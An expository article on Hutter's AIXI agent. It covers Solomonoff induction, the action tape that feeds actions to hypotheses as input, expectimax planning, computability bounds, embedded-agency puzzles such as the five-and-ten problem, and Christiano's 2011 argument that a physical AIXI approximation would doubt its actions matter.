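# The action tape in AIXI and the problem of modelling oneself

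## Universal prediction, and why a predictor has trouble predicting itself

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It describes how an agent with unlimited computing power might learn to act in any world that a computer program could simulate. It combines a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 with the ordinary rule of choosing the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a standard of comparison and as a simplified case for studying what goes wrong with ideal agents.

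AIXI predicts what it will perceive but never what it will do. Every hypothesis about the world receives the agent's actions as input on a separate tape, the action tape. Solomonoff's theory and a short argument about where it stops working explain this design.

### The loop of action and percept

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world, begins with a man playing a video game. He presses a button, and the game returns a new picture and perhaps some points. The button press is an action, the picture is an observation, and the points are a reward. The observation and reward together make up a percept. He keeps pressing buttons, and the sequence of his actions and percepts so far is called the history.

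In this loop, the player's policy gives his next action, or the probabilities of his possible actions, for every history. The environment, here the game, gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and latest action. The agent chooses action a_t at time t and receives percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. It tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The next percept may depend on the whole history, not only the current screen, so a choice in the first level of a game may reduce the reward in the last.

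AIXI starts out not knowing which game it is in, so besides planning, it needs a method of learning from what it has seen.

### Programs as hypotheses

A predictor that takes no actions sees a sequence of bits, one at a time, and gives a probability for the next one. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. Soares (2015) describes the procedure in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Each program in a fixed programming language gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. After each observation, the predictor removes the programs whose output disagrees with the observed bit. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is then the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

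Suppose the bits so far are 010101 and only two programs still fit them: a 10-bit program that keeps alternating and a 14-bit program that prints only 1s from here on. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. If the next bit is 1 instead, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the weight.

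Written generally, the probability that a sequence begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the prediction that a 1 follows x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no program in the sum is the beginning of another, and the standard constructions see to that.

This is Bayesian updating in its simplest form, because a program without randomness gives each bit a probability of either 1 or 0. To include hypotheses that involve chance, one can write the same kind of object as a mixture, ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), in which each hypothesis ν assigns its own probabilities and starts with a weight w_ν above zero. After each bit, one multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the bit, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave it. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg,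 2026), a critical survey of the theory, describes a theorem that both constructions yield the same class of objects. Such a mixture is usually called the universal distribution.

The case for the mixture ξ rests on the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w_μ μ(x), where μ is the true source and w_μ is its weight. The inequality holds for every string x because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w_μ μ(x). Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster loses one bit if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened and two bits if it gave 1/4. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of μ by at most −log w_μ. If the true source has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the excess is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. This bound implies that, with probability 1, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

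Convergence is also fast. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, if a predictor that knows the source makes E errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make E plus a term of order √E. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that the theorem does not require the future to resemble the past, so the source may contain other agents that are also learning. But convergence is guaranteed only with probability 1, and Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, show that some versions of the universal distribution fail to converge on some random sequences.

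The preference for short programs is the most famous part of the theory, but Sterkenburg doubts that the theory's results depend much on it. The proof requires only that the true source has some weight above zero, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If this condition fails, the proof does not apply.

### Missing probability

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. Such a program adds its weight to M(x) for the string x it printed, but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1). M(x0) and M(x1) can therefore add up to less than M(x). A probability assignment with this defect is called a semimeasure.

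*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example, equivalent to a source that outputs nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever. The first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The remaining probability of 1/2 is not assigned to any continuation.

Such programs stay in the mixture because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will keep printing, so the missing probability needs an interpretation. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines it as the chance that the agent dies, and shows that for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to entering a state with reward zero. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as ignorance, since the hypothesis merely offers no further prediction, and they know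 of no strong argument that it matches a real chance of death. Sterkenburg thinks semimeasures are there mainly because they are mathematically necessary.

They are needed for a weaker notion of computability. M is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. To estimate M(x), this program runs all programs in parallel and adds each one's weight to a total when it finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x).

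The predictions are harder to approximate, because each is a ratio M(x1)/M(x) and the estimates of both numbers keep rising during the computation. Suppose the search has found programs with a total weight of 1/8 for x1 and 1/4 for x, which makes the estimated prediction 1/2. If it then finds a program of weight 1/4 that prints x followed by a 0, the estimate of M(x) rises to 1/2 and the prediction drops to 1/4. A later find may push it up again. The predictions eventually settle, but there is no way to know when they have. A quantity that can be approximated in this way is called limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare the procedure to an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a preliminary answer.

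### Doing the opposite

No computable predictor is nearly as good as the universal one, because each fails on some computable sequence. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the simplest argument for this. Given any computable predictor that names the next bit, we can write a program that runs it on the empty sequence and prints the opposite of its answer. The program then runs the predictor on the bits printed so far, prints the opposite again, and repeats this forever. The predictor is wrong about every bit, even though the sequence is computable. The program is longer than the predictor only by the few lines that call the predictor and flip its answer, so a simple predictor fails on a simple sequence.

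Predicting with probabilities does not help, because the program then prints whichever bit has the lower probability. The predictor never assigns the printed bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per step, while a forecaster who knew the program would have no loss. Hilary Putnam used this type of argument, called a diagonal argument, in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, the argument shows that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on all computable sequences.

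Solomonoff's predictor M avoids contradiction because it is not computable. If it were, the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of M's prediction would also be computable, and would have some weight in the mixture, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By construction, M would give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), but by the inequality above, it would give them at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. These bounds contradict each other at the 101st bit. Since M is not computable, the contrary sequence can lie outside the hypothesis class, where the guarantee does not apply, and M can keep mispredicting it without contradiction.

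The weaker notion of computability partly succeeds here. As a distribution over whole sequences, M is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of the hypotheses in its own mixture, and a source that drew its bits at random from M would pose no problem. But forecasting and deciding require M's predictions, the conditional probabilities of the next bit, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that these are not lower semicomputable. If they could be approximated from below, an algorithm could write 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed 1/2, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate must eventually pass 1/2 each time, because an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor learns it. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the guarantee.

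Admitting all limit-computable predictors into the class doesn't help either. The first diagonal argument applies again at that level, with an oracle for the halting problem added, and Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level of the standard hierarchy.

### From predictor to agent

When the predictor belongs to an agent that plans, the agent compares the predicted results of its possible actions and takes the action with the best one. Its action is therefore a function of its predictions, just as the contrary bit was. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, observes that such an agent decides which situations its model will face next. If the model must also forecast the agent's actions, its forecast affects the choice being forecast.

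In the worst case, no forecast can be right, because an agent might take whichever action it considers less likely. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build something different.

An agent that wants reward is not usually so contrary, and its actions may be easy to predict. It may press the same button all day. But the convergence theorem no longer guarantees that the predictions will become accurate. AIXI chooses by comparing quantities that no program in its hypothesis class can compute, so its actions come from a process outside the class, and a mixture over complete histories would lack the grain of truth that the theorem requires. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, their other paper of that year, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) find so few useful guarantees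 about the action sequence that they analyse it as though an adversary had picked it. This is a worst-case assumption, and a real agent may never act that way.

The problem remains even for a smaller agent. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes the predictor more than t steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains it does too. The predictor therefore excludes every such world and gives its own existence a probability of zero.

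Successful self-prediction also causes a problem. If an agent choosing between five dollars and ten is certain it will take the ten, it can't compare the options using ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a result given that it takes the five is the probability of taking the five and getting that result, divided by the probability of taking the five. Both probabilities are zero, so the fraction is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent therefore expects going right to be disastrous, whatever lies down that path.

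Hutter avoided the problem by leaving actions out of what AIXI predicts, while later authors enlarged the hypothesis class with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Hutter's approach suits a dualistic agent, whose model of the world leaves out the process that chooses its actions. The man with the controller is dualistic with respect to his game, and AIXI is dualistic with respect to everything. Reflective oracles suit an embedded agent, which is computed by the world it acts in and can be changed by it. Any physical robot is embedded, since its processor obeys the same physics as the objects around it.

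Embedded agents may also meet copies of themselves, and what they should do then can depend on how they judge actions. Meulemans and colleagues use the twin prisoner's dilemma as their test case. In it, two copies of one agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause as an intervention on the world. It recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice affects the other's. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what an agent should expect after learning that it took that action. It recommends cooperating here, because a copy that learns it has cooperated should expect its twin to have done the same.

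## 2000 to 2005: Hutter gives the actions to the environment as input

Solomonoff's predictor is enough when the forecaster's actions don't affect what comes next. A chess player or a robot partly determines what it will see, so its hypotheses have to specify what would follow each possible action. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) kept Solomonoff's mixture but made each hypothesis a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts as output. Hutter wrote the agent's name as AIξ, after the Greek letter for the universal mixture, and asked readers in a footnote to pronounce and spell it AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) used that spelling, and his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* contains the definitions and theorems that later papers cite.

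### Two machines and two tapes

Hutter describes the agent and the environment as two abstract computers called Turing machines. Each machine has a private working tape, and the two machines share two more tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, called the action tape, and the environment reads them there. The environment writes percepts on the other for the agent to read.

The machines take turns. The agent writes a_1, the environment reads it and writes e_1, the agent reads e_1 and writes a_2, and so on. Neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Hutter calls machines that follow this order chronological Turing machines.

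So far the arrangement is symmetrical, since each machine takes the other's output as its input. Hutter breaks the symmetry by marking part of every percept as reward, which only the agent tries to increase. The learning is also asymmetrical, because AIXI considers every program that might be producing the percepts but has no hypotheses about the program that produces the actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes this as Solomonoff induction on the percepts alone, with the actions as an additional input.

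To test a program against the history, AIXI puts the actions it took on the program's action tape, runs the program and compares the output with the percepts it received. Suppose the agent took actions 1, 1, 0 and received rewards 1, 1, 0. A program that outputs each action as the reward passes the test, and so does a program that ignores its input and prints 1, 1, 0. A program that always prints 1 fails at the third step. The test does not require a program to model why the agent switched from 1 to 0, because the actions are supplied as input.

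### Chronological semimeasures

Some environments involve chance, so Hutter also needs hypotheses that give probabilities. In the notation of later papers, ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e_1 to e_t when it receives the actions a_1 to a_t. The double bar separates the percepts, which ν predicts, from the actions, which ν reads on its tape. It differs from the single bar of conditional probability because ν assigns no probability to the actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) warn in *On the Computability of AIXI* that ν is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

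The rule about taking turns becomes the chronological condition:

ν(e_1:t || a_1:∞) = ν(e_1:t || a′_1:∞) whenever a_1:t = a′_1:t.

If two action tapes agree up to time t, the percepts up to time t have the same probabilities on both. A machine that meets this condition may read only the actions up to a_t before it writes e_t. An environment violates the condition if it gives a reward today that depends on what the agent does tomorrow. It may still predict tomorrow's action from the earlier history, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, but it can't read that action from the tape.

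Programs that stop producing output cause the same missing probability as in Solomonoff's theory, so Hutter requires only an inequality:

Σ ν(e_1:t || a_1:t) ≤ ν(e_<t || a_<t), where the sum runs over all values of e_t and e_<t means the percepts before time t.

A function that satisfies both conditions is a chronological semimeasure. The amount of missing probability can depend on the agent's action. For example, if a program prints a percept after action 0 but runs forever without printing one after action 1, all of the probability is missing after action 1 and none after action 0. The left side of the inequality can therefore vary with a_t, although the bound on the right cannot. Hutter points out this dependence as a subtlety of his definition.

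AIXI's hypothesis class consists of all the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, and its beliefs are their weighted sum:

ξ^AI(e_1:t || a_1:t) = Σ w_ν ν(e_1:t || a_1:t).

Hutter sets the weight w_ν to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. He also builds the mixture from deterministic programs, as Solomonoff did, by summing the weights of the programs that turn a_1:t into e_1:t. The two versions differ by at most a constant factor.

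Building the sum requires a list of all the environments in the class, but no algorithm can recognise which functions belong on it. Hutter therefore goes through every function that a program can approximate from below and corrects the ones that break the rules. As the estimates for a function rise, his procedure accepts new ones only if the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to no more than the probability already accepted for the history before them. This leaves functions that obey the rules unchanged and turns any other function into a chronological semimeasure, which does no harm because the list already contains all of them.

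### How the weights change

After a history, the weight of environment ν is

w_ν · ν(e_<t || a_<t) / ξ^AI(e_<t || a_<t).

The actions appear only to the right of the double bar. When the agent writes a_t on the tape, the weights don't change, because the numerator and denominator both concern percepts up to time t − 1. The weights change only when e_t arrives, by the same Bayesian updating as in Solomonoff's mixture.

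An action can therefore affect how much the agent learns, since some actions lead to more informative percepts, but the agent never treats its choice of an action as evidence about the world. If the hypotheses predicted actions as well as percepts, a hypothesis that had predicted the action would gain weight as soon as the agent took it.

### The expectimax formula

AIXI chooses its action at time t by the rule

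a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ^AI(e_1:m || a_1:m).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the probability of the real percepts so far followed by imagined ones up to step m, given the real actions so far followed by imagined ones. Step m is the last one that counts, so r_t + … + r_m is the total reward still to come in that imagined future. Each Σ adds up the results over the percepts that might arrive at that step, weighted by their probabilities. Each max picks the best action at its step. The argmax at the front returns the best first action, not its value.

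Dividing everything by ξ^AI(e_<t || a_<t), the probability of the history so far, would give the true expected reward. Hutter omits this divisor because it is the same for every action under consideration and so can't change which action has the highest expected reward.

The sums and maxima must alternate because the agent will have seen e_t by the time it chooses a_{t+1}. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) compares the pattern to minimax, which chess programs use to look ahead. Minimax assumes that an opponent will make the worst possible reply, while expectimax averages over replies.

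Planning requires some assumption about what the agent will do later. The later maxima in this formula mean that AIXI evaluates its present action as though all its later actions will also be optimal, which is known as sequential planning. Wyeth writes that AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

### Three environments and two steps

A small example shows the whole calculation. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. It lives for two steps and considers three environments.

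| Environment | Starting weight | Reward after action 1 | Reward after action 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equals the action | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward is the opposite of the action | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward is always 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent starts with action 1. Only the environment that copies the action pays, so the probability of a reward is 1/2. If the reward comes, the copying environment has all the weight, the agent takes action 1 again, and its total is 2. If no reward comes, the copying environment drops out and the other two have a weight of 1/2 each. Action 1 is now worthless, while action 0 pays with probability 1/2, so the agent switches to 0 and expects a total of 0.5. Starting with action 1 is therefore worth

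1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 1.25.

Suppose it starts with action 0 instead. Only the opposite environment pays, with probability 1/4, and after a reward the agent repeats action 0 for a total of 2. With probability 3/4 it gets nothing. The weights are then 2/3 for the copying environment and 1/3 for the one that never pays, so the agent does best to take action 1 and expects 2/3. Starting with action 0 is worth

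1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 1.0.

AIXI takes action 1. The difference of 0.25 comes entirely from the first reward, which has an expected value of 0.5 after action 1 and 0.25 after action 0. The second reward has an expected value of 0.75 either way.

The alternation of sums and maxima matters even in a problem this small. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance could do no better than 1, 1, which is worth 1.0 because it earns 2 in the copying environment and nothing elsewhere. The extra 0.25 comes from being able to switch when the first action earns nothing. Hutter also gives a version of the formula that searches over complete policies, such as "take 1, then repeat it if it paid and switch if it didn't". He proves that both versions choose the same actions, since choosing a reply in advance for every possible percept gives the same result as waiting for the percept and then choosing.

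The calculation never needed the probability that the agent would start with action 1, and the probabilities of the first percept show that no such number exists. After action 1, rewards of 1 and 0 have probabilities 1/2 and 1/2. After action 0, they have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The four numbers add up to 2, so they form two separate distributions, one for each action, rather than a single distribution over the four pairs of action and reward. Wyeth and Hutter make the same point in general terms when they say that ξ^AI, as a function of the whole history, is not even a semimeasure.

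### What the tape makes possible

Because actions are input, AIXI can always predict what would happen if it did a, even if it has never taken a or is certain to reject it. It writes a on the imagined tape and computes the probabilities of the percepts. Ordinary conditioning on an action fails when the action has probability zero, but ξ^AI assigns no probabilities to actions. The prediction for the next percept is ξ^AI(e_1:t || a_1:t) divided by ξ^AI(e_<t || a_<t). The divisor is never zero, because for any finite string of percepts the class contains a program that prints it whatever the actions are.

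The convergence theorem also still holds, because the inequality behind it holds for the true environment μ whatever the actions are: ξ^AI(e_1:t || a_1:t) ≥ w_μ μ(e_1:t || a_1:t). In Hutter's proof the actions are "pure spectators". Both sides of the inequality are conditioned on them, and the proof makes no assumption about how they were produced. The theorem concerns the difference between the probability that AIXI gave to the percept that arrived and the probability that μ gave to it. Over an unlimited lifetime, the expected sum of the squared differences is at most ½ ln(1/w_μ), which is about 35 for an environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The differences therefore converge to zero with probability 1.

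The true environment can be any member of the class whose probabilities sum to one. The theorem requires a grain of truth only for the process that produces the percepts, so it does not matter that AIXI's actions come from an uncomputable process.

But the theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. An agent that takes action 1 forever can't distinguish an environment where the reward equals the action from one where the reward is always 1, since both give it the same percepts. It may predict its own future perfectly and still be wrong about what action 0 would do. Hutter noted this gap in 2000. For AIXI's choices to approach those of an agent that knows the environment, the predictions for untaken actions would have to converge too, and he knew of relevant environments in which they might not.

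Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows how much can depend on one untaken action. In one environment, a first action of 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and a first action of 0 leads to no reward ever. In the other environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. No agent that starts without knowing which environment it is in can do well in both. If AIXI chooses the wrong first action, it will learn to predict with complete accuracy that its rewards will be zero. Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. By that measure, the agent has made one mistake, which it had too little information to avoid.

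Learning to act can also take far longer than learning to predict. Hutter imagines an environment in which one action always earns a reward and the others never do. If there are 65,536 equally plausible candidates, an agent can only try them in turn and may fail 65,535 times, although 16 bits are enough to identify the right one. A predictor of binary sequences that starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁶ on the true deterministic source makes at most 16 errors, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. Hutter therefore had no general bound on lost reward to match Solomonoff's bound on errors. He attributes part of the difficulty to the action tape, since ξ^AI is a distribution over percepts and not over actions. His main claim was that AIXI is the best possible agent that starts without knowledge of its environment, which he expected to be true but had not proved.

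### An agent that proves theorems about itself

The value of having the action as an input is clearest in comparison with an agent that lacks it. Demski and Garrabrant describe one in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can take a five- or ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get the most money. It has access to its own source code and the universe's, and it decides by searching for proofs. The universe is a program U that outputs 10 if the agent's program A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5.

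The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the ten. One would expect it to find none, since the ten is worth more.

With enough time to search, the agent takes the five. Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0". Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the five, because 5 is greater than 0. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because A does not output 10, and in logic an "if-then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P has a proof, P is true.

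The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning too, so Löb's theorem applies. According to the theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the agent finds it and takes five dollars because it concludes that taking ten would bring nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step in it is valid, and more thinking doesn't help, because the agent's choice makes the statement true. They admit that they biased the example slightly by writing the agent to take the five if it finds a proof and the ten if it doesn't. If the agent instead accepts the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and takes whichever action looks better, the outcome depends on its search order.

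AIXI doesn't have this problem. Suppose it has learned that the environment is a program that reads an amount from the action tape and pays that amount. It runs the program with 5 on the tape and gets 5, runs it with 10 on the tape and gets 10, and chooses 10. Neither run contains a false premise, because the program contains no fact about what the agent will do. In Demski and Garrabrant's universe, A is part of U, so "A outputs 10" is either true or false before the agent has finished thinking. Hutter's construction doesn't show how to reason well in such a universe, because it assumes that the agent is outside it.

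### How hard AIXI is to compute

AIXI has to be more powerful than anything in its world, which is possible because it is outside that world. Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. One could then write an environment that runs this program and compares its output with the action tape. The environment gives a reward of 0 until the two first disagree, and a reward of 1 at every step after that. This environment is computable, so it has some weight in the mixture, say 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

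In this environment, AIXI always acts as AIXI would, so it receives 0 at every step. By the convergence theorem, it learns to expect more 0s, and the average future reward it expects from its best action eventually drops below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight is still at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and it would give a reward of 1 per step for any other action. The expected average reward from deviating is therefore at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, more than AIXI expects from its best action. This is a contradiction, so no program computes AIXI's choices.

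How uncomputable AIXI is depends on the details of its definition. Mathematicians rank uncomputable problems in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable problems make up the level Δ1. Limit-computable problems make up Δ2, and these are the problems a machine could solve with an oracle for the halting problem. Δ3 consists of the problems a machine could solve with an oracle for the halting problem of those machines, and so on. The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on AIXI's level.

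| Agent | Exactly optimal action | Action within a small margin ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, with no missing probability | Δ2 (limit-computable) | Δ1 (computable) |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 (limit-computable) |
| AIXI with an unlimited, discounted future, original definition of value | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| AIXI with an unlimited, discounted future, revised definition of value | Δ3 | Δ2 (limit-computable) |

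*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* had described AIXI as limit-computable. Leike and Hutter showed that by default it isn't, for two reasons. One is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Their estimated values may then keep changing order, so a procedure that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can stop once its estimates are close enough.

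The other cause is that the original definition of value, in Hutter's 2005 book, counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts. Suppose action α brings a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β brings a reward of 0.01 and then zeros forever. Under the original definition, α is worth nothing because the environment ends after it, so the agent takes β. The revised definition counts each reward when it arrives, so the agent takes α. The revision also makes the ε-optimal agent limit-computable.

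The lower bounds are less complete. For the original definition with an unlimited future, Leike and Hutter prove that even the ε-optimal agent is not limit-computable, at least for some choices of programming language. For the revised definition, they prove only that the agent is uncomputable for some languages, which leaves a gap between the lower bound and Δ3. Wyeth and Hutter therefore write that exact AIXI may be as hard as Δ3. Leike and Hutter's later journal article, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, keeps the main conclusion that AIXI is not limit-computable but has ε-optimal approximations that are.

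Two posts by Wyeth in 2026 cover the mathematics behind these results. *The arithmetic hierarchy of real functions*, from June, introduces a paper with Hutter on classifying functions of real numbers by how hard they are to compute. The classification helps determine whether a value function, which combines predictions by adding and multiplying them, is harder to compute than the predictions themselves. Wyeth intended the work as groundwork for studying AIXI, and it does not establish a new level in the hierarchy for the agent.

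*An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, from August, presents a new result by Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Hutter: a limit-computable mixture of all the computable probability measures. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. The method resembles Hutter's correction procedure of 2000. It treats each program's output as a series of ever narrower limits on the probabilities of strings, checks that the limits are consistent with one another, and stops adding limits when the program breaks a rule. It then picks a measure that fits the limits accepted so far. This leaves a program that computes a proper measure unchanged and turns any other program into some computable measure.

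Wyeth suggests basing AIXI on this mixture. The mixture would lose no probability, so the original and revised definitions of value would agree. But its predictions, like those of the universal distribution, are only limit-computable, so ties would be as hard to detect as before. The post has not been peer reviewed, and Wyeth warns that it may contain errors. The 2015 bounds remain the best known for AIXI itself.

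By all of these bounds, AIXI is harder to compute than the environments it considers. An environment that ran a second AIXI, or a copy of the agent itself, and used its choices to determine the percepts would therefore fall outside this class. AIXI may still predict well in such an environment, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

Hutter's 2000 paper also contains a computable version of the agent. In every cycle, this version runs all policies up to a fixed length for a fixed time and selects the best output. Like the time-limited predictor that Soares imagined, the agent takes too long to run to be among the programs it considers.

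## 2011: The argument that AIXI would conclude its actions do nothing

Two hypotheses can both predict every percept AIXI has received but disagree about what other actions would have led to. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Paul Christiano (2011) used this possibility to argue that a physical machine approximating AIXI would learn physics, come to doubt that its decisions affect anything, and then behave erratically. Forum members had already suggested that such a machine might destroy itself for spare parts or fail to recognise itself in a mirror, but Christiano considered those failures mild by comparison.

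### A computer with two wires

Christiano imagines an agent, A, running on a computer inside an indestructible box. One wire, W1, brings percepts in, and another, W2, carries actions out. The universe follows laws that A can discover, and a short program describes those laws and the initial conditions. He assumes that 10,000 bits added to that program are enough to specify the signals on the two wires. These bits contain instructions such as when to read the voltage on W1 and when to set the voltage on W2.

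He first pretends that A can perform perfect Solomonoff induction, even though it runs on a physical computer. Two programs then explain its percepts. Model 1 simulates the universe but sets the voltage on W2 to whatever is on the action tape, then prints what arrives on W1. Model 2 simulates the universe, including the computer in the box, and ignores the action tape. The simulated computer puts the right voltages on W2 because it is running A.

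Experiments would not let AIXI tell the two models apart, although one commenter expected it to find out quickly whether its output wire was intact and settle on the correct model. The wire is intact in both models, and both predict every percept perfectly. If A outputs a 0 as an experiment, the simulated computer in Model 2 outputs a 0 too. To distinguish the models, A would have to do something that the physics of its computer did not determine.

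The models disagree only about actions that A does not take. If we write a different action on the tape, Model 1 puts a different voltage on W2 and the world may respond differently, but Model 2 prints the same percepts as before. AIXI needs predictions about these untaken actions to compare its options.

### What a difference of 10,000 bits does

Model 1 is longer because it needs instructions for connecting the tape to W2. Christiano puts the difference at about 10,000 bits, so Model 1 starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of Model 2's weight, or about one part in 10³⁰¹⁰. Experience never changes this ratio, because both models give every percept a probability of 1.

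An agent this sure that its actions do nothing might be expected to give up, but AIXI's choice depends only on differences in expected reward. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the two models, and let V₁(a) and V₂(a) be the rewards they predict after action a. The advantage of action a over action b is

w₁ [V₁(a) − V₁(b)] + w₂ [V₂(a) − V₂(b)].

The second bracket is zero because Model 2 predicts the same reward after every action. Suppose Model 1 predicts a reward of 0.9 after a and 0.2 after b. The advantage of a is then 0.7 × w₁, which is extremely small but positive, so AIXI takes a. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI would act as though it were certain of Model 1.

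This holds only for an agent that always finds the exact best action. The limit-computable version of AIXI that Leike and Hutter constructed accepts any action within a margin ε of the best. With a margin of one in a billion and nearly all the weight on Model 2, every action falls within the margin, and the choice may depend on how the program breaks ties. Christiano doesn't discuss this version, but the consequence follows from its definition. It resembles his comment that an agent which used Model 2 and relied on causal control would "go catatonic".

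### Strange hypotheses in between

Exact AIXI has a different problem, because many hypotheses lie between Model 2 and Model 1 in length. Christiano gives a deliberately silly example, Model 3, which works like Model 2 except that if A outputs the string 0011011000111010100, the next percept contains a large reward. The string has 19 bits. If we allow about 100 more bits for the instructions, the weights compare as follows.

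| Hypothesis | What the action tape does | Bits more than Model 2 | Weight relative to Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Model 3 | Nothing, unless the special string appears on it | about 120 | 2⁻¹²⁰ |
| Model 1 | Sets the voltage on W2 | 10,000 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Suppose A lives for a million steps and can receive a reward of at most 1 per step. Under Model 1, good decisions can gain it at most a million, or about 2²⁰. Weighting this by Model 1's probability gives about 2⁻⁹⁹⁸⁰. The reward of 1 for outputting the special string has a weight of 2⁻¹²⁰, which is larger by a factor of about 2⁹⁸⁶⁰, so A outputs the string.

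No reward comes, so A rules out Model 3. It then moves on to Model 4, which has the same form but a different string. There are 524,288 strings of 19 bits, so A could eventually try them all. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, and the hypothesis for each is only about 1,100 bits longer than Model 2. No agent could test them all before turning to Model 1. Other strange hypotheses can predict changes that happen later. A hypothesis that some action starts to produce reward at the millionth step needs only about 20 bits to specify the step, and nothing that happens before then can refute it.

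Christiano doesn't expect A to work through a list of strings, because other hypotheses would affect its behaviour in more complicated ways. He claims that hypotheses with no connection to A's real influence on the world would determine what it does.

One commenter objected that Model 2 has no effect on AIXI's choice, so AIXI might as well consider only hypotheses that respond to the tape. Christiano answered that this restriction doesn't remove Model 3, which responds to the tape and is only slightly longer than Model 2.

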